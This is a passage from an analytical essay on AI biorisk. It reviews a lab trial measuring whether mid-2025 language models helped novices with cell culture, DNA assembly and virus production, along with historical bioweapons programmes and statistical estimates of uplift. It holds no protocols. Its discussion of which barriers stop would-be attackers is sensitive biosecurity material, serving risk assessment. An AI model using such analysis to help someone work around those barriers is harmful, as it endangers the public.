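Cell culture provides the best evidence that the models helped. Of the 77 people with models, 53 succeeded, compared with 42 of the 76 without (*p* = 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and the successful ones typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference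 (*p* = 0.025).

These *p*-values make the evidence look a little stronger than it is. The researchers used one-sided tests, which test only for a benefit from the models and roughly halve the *p*-value when the result favors them. They also did not correct for testing several tasks separately. The result for regular attenders excludes people who dropped out, although the two groups lost almost the same number (12 and 13). A modest benefit in cell culture is likely, but the trial does not establish it firmly.

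Surprisingly, more than half of the novices in the internet group taught themselves cell culture from ordinary websites and videos. Biologists usually learn this skill from a colleague, since it depends on careful handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The trial's paper describes the success rate as much higher than anticipated, although the researchers had assumed almost exactly that rate in their planning. Either way, the result counts against the view that novices need a teacher to pick up "somatic" tacit knowledge. DNA assembly and virus production stopped most people.

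### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

If the assumed rates had been right, about 14 people in the internet group and 31 in the other would have completed the core sequence. A trial of this size would have detected such a difference about 90% of the time. Only nine people in total completed the sequence, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Experts and forecasters surveyed separately had also expected higher rates in both groups.

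A trial's power is the chance that it will find a significant difference if a real one of a given size exists. Because so few people in the internet group succeeded, the researchers calculated that their trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. Doubling the odds, from about 0.07 to 0.14, would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and the trial would probably have missed an increase of that size. Even for a tripling of the odds, to a rate of about 17%, power was only 73%.

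The trial's confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with models to 6.9 points better, so the 21.6-point gain that the researchers had planned for is very unlikely. However, the interval for the ratio extends up to a 2.62-fold increase, so it still includes the planned 2.15-fold increase (40.4/18.8).

Doubling even a small success rate would matter if many people tried, and the trial cannot exclude that.

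With the same kind of test and a starting success rate of 6.6%, researchers would need roughly 440 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. That is nearly six times as many as Active Site recruited. They could instead give participants more time or choose tasks that about half of them complete, since differences are easier to detect when success is neither rare nor nearly universal.

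### The pooled estimate and the intermediate steps

To get more from the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They did this post hoc, meaning that it was not part of their original plan, so it counts for less than the main result. In outline, the model gives participant *i* a probability *p* of completing task *j*, where

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*x*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ.

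Here *a*ⱼ reflects how easy the task is, *u*ᵢ is the participant's general skill, and *x*ᵢ is 1 for someone with AI models and 0 for someone without. The effect of having AI models, *b*ⱼ, can differ between tasks, but the statistical model assumes that the effects are similar, so the estimate for a task with few successes depends partly on results from the other tasks.

For a typical task of this kind, the pooled estimate is that novices with models are 1.42 times as likely to succeed as those without, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of any benefit. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Three alternative versions of the analysis gave broadly similar pooled results.

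The estimate of 1.42 is the best single summary of the trial, but it is imprecise. It applies to a hypothetical new task, and five tasks are too few to judge well how much the effect varies between tasks. The estimate's upper limit is more useful because it suggests that a gain as large as the one Zhang and colleagues reported on written and computer tasks is unlikely in the laboratory, at least with models from mid-2025. They reported a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy with similar models, or about 3.5-fold as a ratio of success rates, the measure used for the 1.42 estimate.

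The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, such as requesting materials or growing a first batch of cells, and counted how many people reached each one. More people with models than without reached 21 of the 22 steps, all but the final step of DNA assembly. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17, apparently because of a different way of counting steps.) When the researchers analysed progress through each task as a whole, the probability that models helped ranged from 81% to 96%.

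The group with models led at 21 of the 22 steps, but the steps are not independent evidence. Participants must pass the first three steps of a task to reach the fourth, so a group that starts well will tend to lead at every later step too. The count also depends on how the researchers defined the steps. For virus production, they had preregistered a demanding intermediate milestone, which about 13% of each group reached. The group with models was ahead at that stage only on a more lenient measure.

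These results are consistent with models helping people get started. A novice who does not know what to order or where to begin can get a plan from a model in minutes. That matters for risk if it keeps people going who would otherwise have given up. The trial followed participants for only eight weeks, and an attacker could have much longer, so the trial cannot show whether early help eventually leads to more finished projects.

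### Why the models did not help more

People with models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort, so the first group's loss of confidence probably had more to do with the models than with the difficulty of the tasks.

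YouTube's popularity suggests that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. A video can show how to hold a flask or what healthy cells look like, while a novice with a written answer has to interpret a description.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* also offers two explanations for the contrast with benchmark scores. One concerns the tests: experts write the questions in VCT and LAB-Bench, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. The other concerns the users, who may not have drawn out the full ability of the models. Some hardly used them at all, and 40% never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment can be the quickest way to explain it. (The picture count leaves out Claude, whose records did not include uploaded files, so the true share may be lower.)

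If poor use of the models was the main problem, one might expect heavier users to have done better. The researchers found no clear sign of this in cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. But their estimate was imprecise, and the odds of success could have been anywhere from 0.71 to 2.73 times as high for each standard step up in use. People who are struggling also tend to ask more questions, which could hide a benefit from asking. The comparison therefore does little to settle whether better prompting would have helped.

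The chat records show a clearer difference between tasks. In cell culture, participants could get usable step-by-step instructions. DNA assembly also required them to analyse genetic sequences and choose which pieces to join, and the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the control group, but they were no quicker to request the right ones.

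### Wrong advice in the DNA task

Finding out how often bad advice was to blame requires someone to read hundreds of pages of conversation and notice where a model went wrong. A person who helped to set up the trial lists this among the unsolved problems for future studies, in an account published by METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) describes how SecureBio and RAND did this for part of the DNA task. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and decide how to join them. Someone can do all of this with just the sequences and a computer, so models should be especially useful for this step.

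In the original trial data, requesting the right materials looked easy. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, 56 had apparently asked for the right ones, but only 12 went on to complete the task. A reader would probably conclude from those numbers that most people failed because of poor manual skills.

But the original coding gave credit to anyone whose request included the right pieces, even if they had asked for several wrong ones as well. SecureBio and RAND checked the participants' notebooks to see what each person had actually used in their final attempt:

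- 60 people requested materials.
- 33 of them used the right pieces.
- 29 of those also used a method that could work.
- 12 of those completed the task.

So 31 of the 60 could not have succeeded, however good their lab work was. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 succeeded (41%). The original coding implied 12 of 56 (21%).

Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate of how often the hands-on work succeeds, since the people who chose the wrong pieces might have failed in the laboratory even with the right ones. This caution seems right, because people who can pick the correct pieces, or can tell that a model's answer is wrong, may well be more careful in the laboratory too.

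Even so, the estimate gives some idea of the difference better advice might have made. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the DNA task. That is 32% of the group with models, compared with the actual 16% and the internet group's 18%. The effect on the core sequence would have been more limited, because only 14 people with models produced enough virus. If all 14 had also assembled the DNA, completion of the core sequence would have risen from 5.2% to 18%, nearly three times the internet group's rate. This is close to a best case, although people who lost less time on the DNA task might also have got further with the virus.

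Participants could misread or ignore good advice, so a wrong choice does not prove that a model recommended it. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on the conversations as well as the notebooks, and report that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. It is less clear whether this left people worse off than the internet group, because novices searching the web also make mistakes. Under the looser original coding, the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

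The Active Site researchers chose these models partly for their scores on Cloning Scenarios, the LAB-Bench questions about this kind of work. But novices' prompts can be much poorer than benchmark questions, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models did much worse on poor prompts than 2026 models. The explanations therefore overlap. A novice asks a vague question, the model gives a wrong answer, and the novice does not know enough to reject it.

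The reanalysis weakens some commentators' claim that the trial confirmed that tacit knowledge protects against misuse by novices. If about half of the failures in the DNA task were already certain before lab work began, the trial is weaker evidence for a barrier that only practice can remove. Hand skills may still matter a good deal, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed.

### Other laboratory studies

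Earlier studies of people working in a laboratory were small, short or both. *Measuring Skill-Based Uplift from AI in a Real Biological Laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025) compared ten novices trying to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Those with an AI model tended to do better, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few participants, even a large difference could fail to reach significance. For example, if there were five people in each group, four successes against one would give a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.21.

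A study this small is more useful for showing how models fail. Early on, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and sound as well as text, hoping it would give novices richer instruction. Participants found it distracting, and it kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. An expert would have ignored this, but a novice who had never seen the machine might keep looking for the button. The team switched to a text-based model with a research tool, which reduced such problems.

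In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that some models could outperform PhD-level scientists at troubleshooting in biology and could use software tools to produce workable DNA designs and protocols. These findings concern the quality of the models' advice. The institute has also done hands-on work, which Active Site's researchers count among the earlier studies that were small or short. Studies like these can show that some novices manage a task with a model's help, but they give only a rough idea of how many would have managed without one.

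OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025) tested whether a model could improve an existing method for assembling DNA, with people carrying out the model's suggestions. The model's changes improved the method, so at least some of its ideas worked on real biological material and not only in a grader's judgement. This result is relevant to how much a model could speed up a competent laboratory, but it has little bearing on novices because the work did not compare beginners with and without the model.

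### What newer models might change

Developers had already released stronger models by the time the trial's results appeared in February 2026. The researchers caution against using the trial as a worst-case estimate of what frontier models could do. They note that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols, and that users are growing more familiar with AI.

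Improvement seems most likely on the DNA task. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. These models also handle badly written prompts better, so users need less prompting skill. If so, part of what looked like a lack of skill among the novices was a weakness of the models that developers have already reduced. But this evidence concerns the models' answers, not how well novices use them. A novice still has to notice the right answer, trust it and carry it out, and in Zhang and colleagues' trial people often scored below the models they were using.

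Scores on tests of practical knowledge have risen more gradually. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on VCT. The model scored about eight points higher than o3, one of the models in the trial, but missed nearly half the questions. A novice who relied on it would still get many wrong answers to hard questions, although the questions in a beginner's project may be easier than those in the tests.

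Cell culture has less room for a large relative gain, because 55% of people succeeded with the internet alone and even a perfect assistant could raise that rate by a factor of at most about 1.8. Virus production is harder to predict, because few people succeeded and nobody has published a similar breakdown of why the rest failed.

Better written advice may do little to teach skills that participants preferred to learn from videos. A model that could watch someone work and correct them might help more, but the red button episode shows how such a system can mislead. Laboratory robots could also do some of the handling, as they did in the ABC-Bench experiments, if the user had access to them.

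No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models from 2026, or one that measures how much models help trained biologists. The lack of a trial with trained biologists is a serious gap, because people with some training may gain more from a model than novices do. Repeating the trial with biology graduates included would show whether the small effect came from the models' limits or the users' inexperience.

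Active Site says it is committed to repeating its study as models improve, and suggests extending the method to people with other skill levels, such as PhD students. METR says a shortage of people who can run such trials well is a bigger obstacle than the cost. The first trial took a team of four more than a year, including designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. METR thinks a later trial could be quicker and just as rigorous, now that researchers have done it once.

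## Barriers that neither benchmarks nor trials measure

The novices in Active Site's trial had a laboratory, a stock of materials and a legitimate reason to use both. Someone who wanted to make a weapon would have to find all of these, probably in secret, and might need skilled colleagues as well. Many sceptics of AI biorisk think these difficulties, and the need for skills that come only from experience, matter more than any information a model can supply. Their evidence comes mostly from the history of weapons programmes.

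### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to put into words, unlike explicit knowledge such as a formula or a protocol. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 about the local understanding that buyers and sellers act on, and to Michael Polanyi, who argued in 1966 that scientists rely on learned practices as well as explicit methods. There are several kinds of tacit knowledge, and some are much easier to test in writing than others.

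Some tacit knowledge could be put into words but has never been written down. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a reader's extracts from a book by the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, explains that scientists often adjust an experiment without recording the change, because they are short of time or do not realise that it matters. An expert can usually explain this knowledge if asked the right question. VCT's writers drew on it, so a written test can cover much of it. But they could only ask about knowledge they were aware of having, and people are often unaware of their own tacit knowledge.

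Motor skill, the "somatic" kind of tacit knowledge, comes only with practice, as in the classic example of riding a bicycle. A written test can check whether a model describes a movement well, but not whether a reader could then perform it. Tests can partly measure the ability to judge by eye. Biologists say healthy cells "look happy" and struggle to explain what they mean, but a test can show a model a photograph and ask about it, as many VCT questions do.

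Communal knowledge is spread across a team. Each specialist on a large project understands one part of it, and together they can do things that no single member could do or fully explain. Question sets barely test this knowledge. A model can provide some information on every specialism, so it might fill in for some missing colleagues, but it has no experience with a particular team's equipment and routines.

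### The sceptics' case from history

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues, partly from interviews with former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists, that developing biological weapons is difficult, slow and expensive, and rarely produces the expected results. In her view, analysts underestimate the difficulty because they reason from nuclear weapons, where the main obstacle is getting the material. Biological materials and equipment have many civilian uses and are easier to buy, so people assume the weapons are easy to make. She thinks the real obstacle is knowing how to work with living organisms, which vary and react to small differences in handling and surroundings.

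She also found that civilian expertise did not transfer easily to weapons work. In an interview for the podcast Hear This Idea, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes a Soviet facility whose founders recruited leading virologists. The virologists needed about five years to learn the work, even with training from scientists at another weapons facility. American weapons scientists told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough.

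*Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* gives her figures for what five programmes spent and achieved.

| Programme | Length | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 60 years | About $35 billion | Several working weapons, but its later and more ambitious research stayed exploratory |
| United States | 27 years | About $700 million | A small arsenal |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective weapons |
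| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassinations |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | No working weapon |

These figures are good evidence that money and equipment are not enough. They are weaker evidence about how much skill a single attack would take, because governments wanted weapons that met military requirements, and a terrorist group might settle for much less. The two largest programmes did produce weapons, so the work was hard but possible.

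One Soviet episode suggests that good advice has limits. An institute received 400 pages of documents and a sample from the scientists who had developed a weapon, but failed to reproduce it after two years of trying. The developers then came to help in person, and it still took three more years. Missing information can hardly explain those three years, since the people who knew most about the weapon were there to answer questions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the delay to the need to adapt any process to a new site, almost to the point of reinventing it. Help from a model with all of the developers' knowledge would presumably not have removed that need, although a project smaller than a state's production line might require less adaptation.

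Kathleen Vogel, whom *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015) credits with identifying the role of tacit knowledge, found something similar in civilian science. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told the Hear This Idea podcast about Vogel's study of a virus experiment from the early 2000s. The experiment looked easy to copy because it relied on online information and commercial supplies, but it depended on a manual step that some members of the laboratory did better than others. A researcher from Belgium spent about a year there learning the step and eventually succeeded, but he could not repeat it at home, perhaps because of something as ordinary as the local water.

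This story is evidence that one manual skill can take a long time to learn, not that most do. More than half of the internet-only novices in Active Site's trial taught themselves to grow cells within eight weeks. The sceptics' argument therefore depends on which skills an attacker would need, which a few selected stories cannot establish.

### What secrecy does to a team

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that bioweapons programmes depend as much on management as on skill. People learn tacit knowledge by working side by side for months, and a team needs open discussion to find out what went wrong. Secret programmes make both harder. Their leaders divide the work so that nobody knows too much, so a scientist with a problem may not know that a colleague has already solved it. Leaders also tend to choose loyal people over competent ones. A dentist once ran one of the South African programme's facilities.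 In the Soviet, Iraqi and Aum Shinrikyo programmes, harsh punishment for failure led staff to report false results.

In the article *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which preceded the book, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) finds the same problems in small programmes as in large ones. A model could ease some of them. Scientists could ask it questions that secrecy stops them from asking colleagues, and someone working alone with a model would have no team to manage. But a model cannot make frightened staff admit that an experiment failed, and its advice will be poor if they give it false results.

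### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the most useful case for judging what a terrorist group could do, because it had far more money and scientific training than most such groups. The Japanese cult released sarin, a chemical weapon, on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had also spent years trying to make biological weapons, but apparently harmed nobody with them. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, reconstructed what happened with the help of key insiders.

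The head of the cult's biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, but the cult chose to work with bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Richard Danzig's view that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could help experts cross this sort of gap between neighbouring fields. The cult's virologist could have learned much of what a bacteriologist knows from a current model, but he would still have needed practice growing bacteria.

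Other problems had little to do with knowledge. Senior members exaggerated their progress to please the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara. The cult shelved its weapons programmes several times for fear of the police, even though they pursued it only half-heartedly. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development*, blame fantastical thinking, ideology and capricious leadership for holding back its engineering in those fields too.

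Yet the cult's chemical programme produced a working weapon under the same leaders and the same secrecy, so bad management alone cannot explain why the biological programme failed. Danzig argues that a trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe, whereas working with living organisms takes more experience. The comparison between the two programmes is rough, because the cult's chemists may have been better qualified for their work than its biologists, but it supports the sceptics' claim that biology poses a special difficulty.

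Bleek argues in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult would probably have failed even if it had overcome the obstacle that most likely stopped it, because several others remained. Suppose, for illustration, that a group must get past five independent obstacles and has a 20% chance at each. Its chance of overcoming all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. An AI model that removed one obstacle completely would make success five times as likely, but the chance would still be only 0.16%. The effect on risk therefore depends heavily on whether a model helps with one step or with all of them.

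Bleek attributes the failure as much to the cult's bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that later groups may be less inept. The cult kept trying after repeated failures, which few trial participants would have the time or motivation to do.

### Laboratories, materials and repeated testing

Virologists have pointed out that a well-equipped laboratory is expensive to set up and hard to acquire without attracting attention. Ho and Berg found that developers' evaluations covered this barrier marginally at best. A model may help someone plan how to get equipment, but carrying out the plan is much harder than writing it.

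They also give two possible replies: many people already have access to such facilities, and an attacker may not need them. The first is stronger. Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a separate threat because insiders can get around checks that would stop an outsider. A model's advice could matter more to an insider who lacks only some expertise than to a novice with nowhere to work.

Materials and testing are further obstacles. Ho and Berg quote a 2025 argument by Norwood that AI is most likely to help with design, but that weapon developers cannot avoid repeated real-world testing. Each round takes time and gives other people another chance to notice. A model that suggests better first attempts could reduce the number of rounds, but nobody can tell from its answers alone how many would remain.

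Li and colleagues defend tests of knowledge against the objection that materials and equipment are the real bottleneck. They expect automation, outsourcing and community laboratories to make equipment less of an obstacle. They also argue that some knowledge helps people get around the remaining obstacles, and that knowledge of more dangerous threats raises the expected harm even if most attempts fail. These are reasons to keep measuring what models know, but they are not evidence that the physical barriers have already fallen.

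Outsiders cannot easily check how high those barriers are. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), substantial expertise and resources were still necessary, but governments and developers keep key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks confidential. This secrecy is sensible, but it means the public debate depends on a few old cases.

### The shortage of people with both skill and motive

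Few people have both the skill and the wish to carry out a biological attack. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that there is so little terrorism because most people do not want to commit it.

Even if very few capable people would carry out an attack, the risk depends on how many people a model makes capable. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. Suppose one in a million capable people would carry out an attack. The expected number of attackers among those 30,000 is 0.03, so there would probably be none. If AI raised the number of capable people to 3 million and the same fraction would attack, the expected number would be 3.

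The value of *m* is invented, and the formula assumes that capable people are as likely as anyone else to want to attack. They may be less likely, since a scientific career gives people a lot to lose, or more likely, if a few people train because they already want to attack. The figure of 30,000 is also uncertain, and may be too high if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that accomplished civilian scientists need years of further learning.

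The formula does show that the rarity of motive offers less protection as ability spreads. Sceptics who rely on that rarity must also argue that models will not make many more people capable, which brings the dispute back to tacit knowledge.

### Can words or machines replace practical skill?

Ho and Berg point out that virologists do not single out hand skill as the main barrier. This is relevant evidence, but experts may be poor judges, because people who have had a skill for decades can forget that others lack it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that she once asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a particular weapon. He said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the process, and at each stage he thought of something else they would have to know. By the end he had changed his mind. American scientists reacted in much the same way.

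In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, because models can put into words much of what makes a technical project succeed. They divide this know-how into separate capabilities and ask whether a model could give guidance on each. They define tacit knowledge so that it stops being tacit once someone has expressed it in words. Harvard's Belfer Center likewise says that language models can help users replace tacit knowledge that once took decades to acquire.

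Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who built a bomb. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, he had no formal scientific training, relied heavily on online sources and repeatedly solved problems on his own. Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory techniques for working with animal viruses.

Breivik's example shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work without a teacher. But he worked with chemicals, and Aum Shinrikyo made a chemical weapon while failing with biological ones. Complexity may also be the wrong measure, because a long chemical procedure that works the same way each time could be easier to learn from text than a short biological one that does not.

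Their argument is strongest for knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been. It is weaker for motor skill, because even a perfect description of a movement doesn't train anyone's hands, and weakest for what a team learns by working together. Good instructions can still shorten practice by telling someone what to watch for and why an attempt failed. The two sides disagree less about whether tacit knowledge exists than about how much of it people with a patient adviser could do without.

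Machines might remove the need for manual skill altogether. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a system in which AI models direct a two-armed robot. The system writes protocols, detects procedural mistakes and grows cells about as well as people do by hand. This already casts doubt on one of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claims. She doubted that a machine could capture the sort of knowledge needed for a tool her interviewer imagined, which could look at cells and tell whether they were healthy.

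Her broader objection to automation is stronger. She points out that machines usually automate only part of a job and create new problems that the user must recognise and fix. Libya and Iraq acquired centrifuges for enriching uranium but left them in their crates because they had nobody who could use them. A laboratory robot is also expensive, and someone has to install and maintain it. AI may reduce the need for skilled users more than earlier technology did, because the same model that runs a machine could help diagnose its faults. But a demonstration by the experts who built a robot does not show that a novice could run it.

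Outsourcing is different because the contractor's staff already have the skill. But they can also ask what the work is for, refuse it or report it, so how much outsourcing helps an attacker depends on how carefully companies check their customers.

### Which objections a better test could answer

Better benchmarks could settle much of the dispute about tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey propose tests based on the elements of a successful technical project, which would cover more than troubleshooting questions do. Testers could also give a model photographs, video and incomplete descriptions from novices, and see whether it asks for the details it needs. If a model did badly, sceptics would have firmer evidence that tacit knowledge still protects against misuse.

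For the other objections, researchers would have to study people, organisations or suppliers as well as models.

| Objection | What could test it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Novices lack hand skill | Longer laboratory trials with harmless tasks | Whether the tasks are as hard as the real ones |
| One person lacks a team's knowledge | Trials comparing teams with individuals who have a model | Whether a team working in secret would do as well |
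| Robots still need experts | Trials in which novices run the equipment | Whether an attacker could get the equipment |
| Laboratories and materials are hard to get | Authorised checks of suppliers and facilities | Private or illegal sources |
| Attackers must test repeatedly | Trials that count failed attempts at harmless tasks | How a real weapon would behave |
| Secrecy damages teams | Historical cases | Whether future groups will be better organised |
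| Few people want to attack | Research on extremism and intelligence work | Rare individuals whom nobody has noticed |

Ho and Berg note that even a good laboratory trial may overstate uplift if the task is too simple or the organisers provide facilities an attacker would lack. Longer trials would give participants more of the time a real attacker has, but no ethics committee would let researchers reproduce an attacker's motive, secrecy or weapon.

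Motive is the barrier that tests of a model are least able to measure. Two models with identical scores would pose different risks if one were available only to vetted scientists and the other to anyone online, because the second would reach many more people who might want to misuse it.

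## Estimates of how large the gap is

Models do better on biology tests than novices using them do in the laboratory. People who write about biorisk often call this difference "the gap", but they may be comparing a model's score with the score of a person using it, uplift on written tasks with uplift in the laboratory, or uplift in the laboratory with the change in the chance of an attack.

### Three comparisons

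Models alone outscored the novices using them on both MBCT and VCT. Hindustan Times exaggerates the gap on VCT by comparing the novices' 28% with the latest models' 55% to 61%, a difference of roughly 30 points. The novices were using models from 2025, and o3, one of the models they had, outscored them by about 16 points.

Romero-Severson and colleagues distinguish between written and laboratory uplift. They use the term "real uplift" only when an AI system makes an untrained person competent at a complex technical task, and contrast it with knowledge-based uplift. Zhang and colleagues measured knowledge-based uplift, and Active Site measured real uplift.

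No trial can measure how laboratory uplift changes the chance of an attack, so the only estimates are forecasts. In a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked people to imagine that a repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift. Under that assumption, the median forecast of the risk of a major outbreak roughly doubled.

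| Comparison | Results | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| MBCT: models alone against novices using them | 49.2% against 25.3% | 1.9 |
| VCT: o3 alone against novices using models | 43.8% against 27.7% | 1.6 |
| Written and computer tasks: novices with models against novices without | About 17% against 5% | About 3.5, or 4.16 as a ratio of odds |
| Typical laboratory task, pooled estimate: with models against without | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
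| Three core laboratory tasks, as observed: with models against without | 5.2% against 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Forecast outbreak risk: after a fivefold laboratory uplift against before | 0.7% against 0.3% | 2.3 |

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) divides uplift into three layers. It describes uplift in information as large and saturated, uplift in design work as substantial but with room to grow, and uplift across the whole path to an attack as low, uncertain and uneven across model generations. This order seems right, but the unevenness may mean very little because there have been few trials and each used different tasks.

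### Why 4.16 and 1.42 cannot simply be divided

The estimate of how much models help on paper (4.16) is a ratio of odds, while the laboratory estimate (1.42) is a ratio of success rates, so dividing them to get 2.9 does not show that models help about three times as much on paper. Chan and colleagues also warn against comparing the estimates directly, because the studies range from written tests to laboratory workflows.

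The odds ratio and the ratio of success rates are nearly equal when success is rare but diverge as it becomes more common. In the laboratory trial, 55.3% of the internet-only group grew cells. If models had multiplied the odds of success by 4.16, the rate would have risen to about 84%, which is only 1.5 times as high. An effect as strong as the one on written tasks could therefore look like a modest ratio in the laboratory because many people succeed without help.

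Comparing the two trials by odds is fairer. In the laboratory trial, the odds of success with models were about 1.8 times the odds without them for cell culture, 1.7 times for virus production and 0.8 times for DNA assembly. All three ratios are well below the other trial's 4.16, so models probably did help less in the laboratory.

The size of the difference is very uncertain. Even if both figures were ratios of the same kind and the two estimates were independent, the quotient of 2.9 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 6.5. The tasks also differed in ways that no conversion can correct for. VCT excludes questions that a web search can answer, whereas people in the laboratory could often find the procedures they needed online.

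### Multiplying small gains along a chain

An attacker has to complete several steps in a row, so small gains at each step could compound into a large one. If there are five independent steps and a model makes success at each 1.4 times as likely, the chance of completing all five rises by a factor of 1.4⁵, or about 5.4.

If a novice starts with a 20% chance of success at each of five steps, as in the Aum Shinrikyo example, raising that to 28% increases the chance of completing all five only from 0.03% to about 0.17%.

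The model made success more than five times as likely, but the novice will still almost certainly fail.

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera gives the example of seven steps that each have a 50% chance of success, so the chance of completing all seven is below 1%. Olvera concludes that the overall odds stay extremely low even if a model helps with some of the steps. That is right for one person. If a model raised four of the steps from 50% to 70%, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to 3.0%. But if 100 people tried, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.8 to 3, so the conclusion also depends on very few people trying.

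A single very hard step can keep the overall chance of success near zero. Suppose the last step in the five-step chain has a 0.1% chance of success that the model cannot improve. The model's help with other steps then raises the overall chance from about 1.6 in a million to about 6 in a million. Even a model that made the other four steps certain could not raise it above 0.1%. So it matters a great deal whether the barriers outside the laboratory are merely difficult or close to impassable for most people.

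### What the independence assumption hides

Treating the steps as independent assumes that someone who has passed four is no more likely than anyone else to pass the fifth, but a careful and persistent person will tend to do well at all of them.

In the extreme case, one person in five can do every step and everyone else can do none. The success rate at each step is still 20%, but the chance that a randomly chosen person completes all five is also 20%, rather than the 0.03% implied by independence. If a model raised the share of able people to 28%, the completion rate would rise only 1.4-fold, but by 8 percentage points instead of 0.14. Assuming independence therefore overstates the relative gain and greatly understates the absolute gain.

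Active Site's results lie between these extremes. In the internet group, 18% of people assembled the DNA and nine people (12%) produced enough virus. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so those nine had completed two of the three core tasks. Five of them had also assembled the DNA. If DNA assembly had been independent of the other two tasks, about 2.2% of the group would have completed all three, but 6.6% did, three times as many.

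*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a ratio of 1.32 for the whole core sequence, from a pooled analysis that allows for differences in skill. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for three tasks would give 2.9. This comparison is not a clean test of the multiplication, because the core sequence includes DNA assembly, where the models gave no visible benefit, but it is still a good reason not to compound the estimate across five steps. Doing so would also widen the interval from 0.74–2.62 to about 0.2 to more than 120, if the true gain is the same at every step.

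The simple chain also allows only one attempt at each step. With three independent attempts, a 20% chance of success at each step becomes 49%, and the chance of completing all five steps rises nearly ninetyfold, from 0.03% to 2.8%, compared with the 5.4-fold gain from the model. Real attempts are not independent, because people who don't know what went wrong tend to repeat the mistake. A model that diagnosed failures well could make later attempts more useful, and measuring only first-try success would miss most of that benefit.

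### What forecasters expected from the laboratory trial

Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results of Active Site's trial were known. The median forecast was that 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, more than double the 12% forecast for the internet group.

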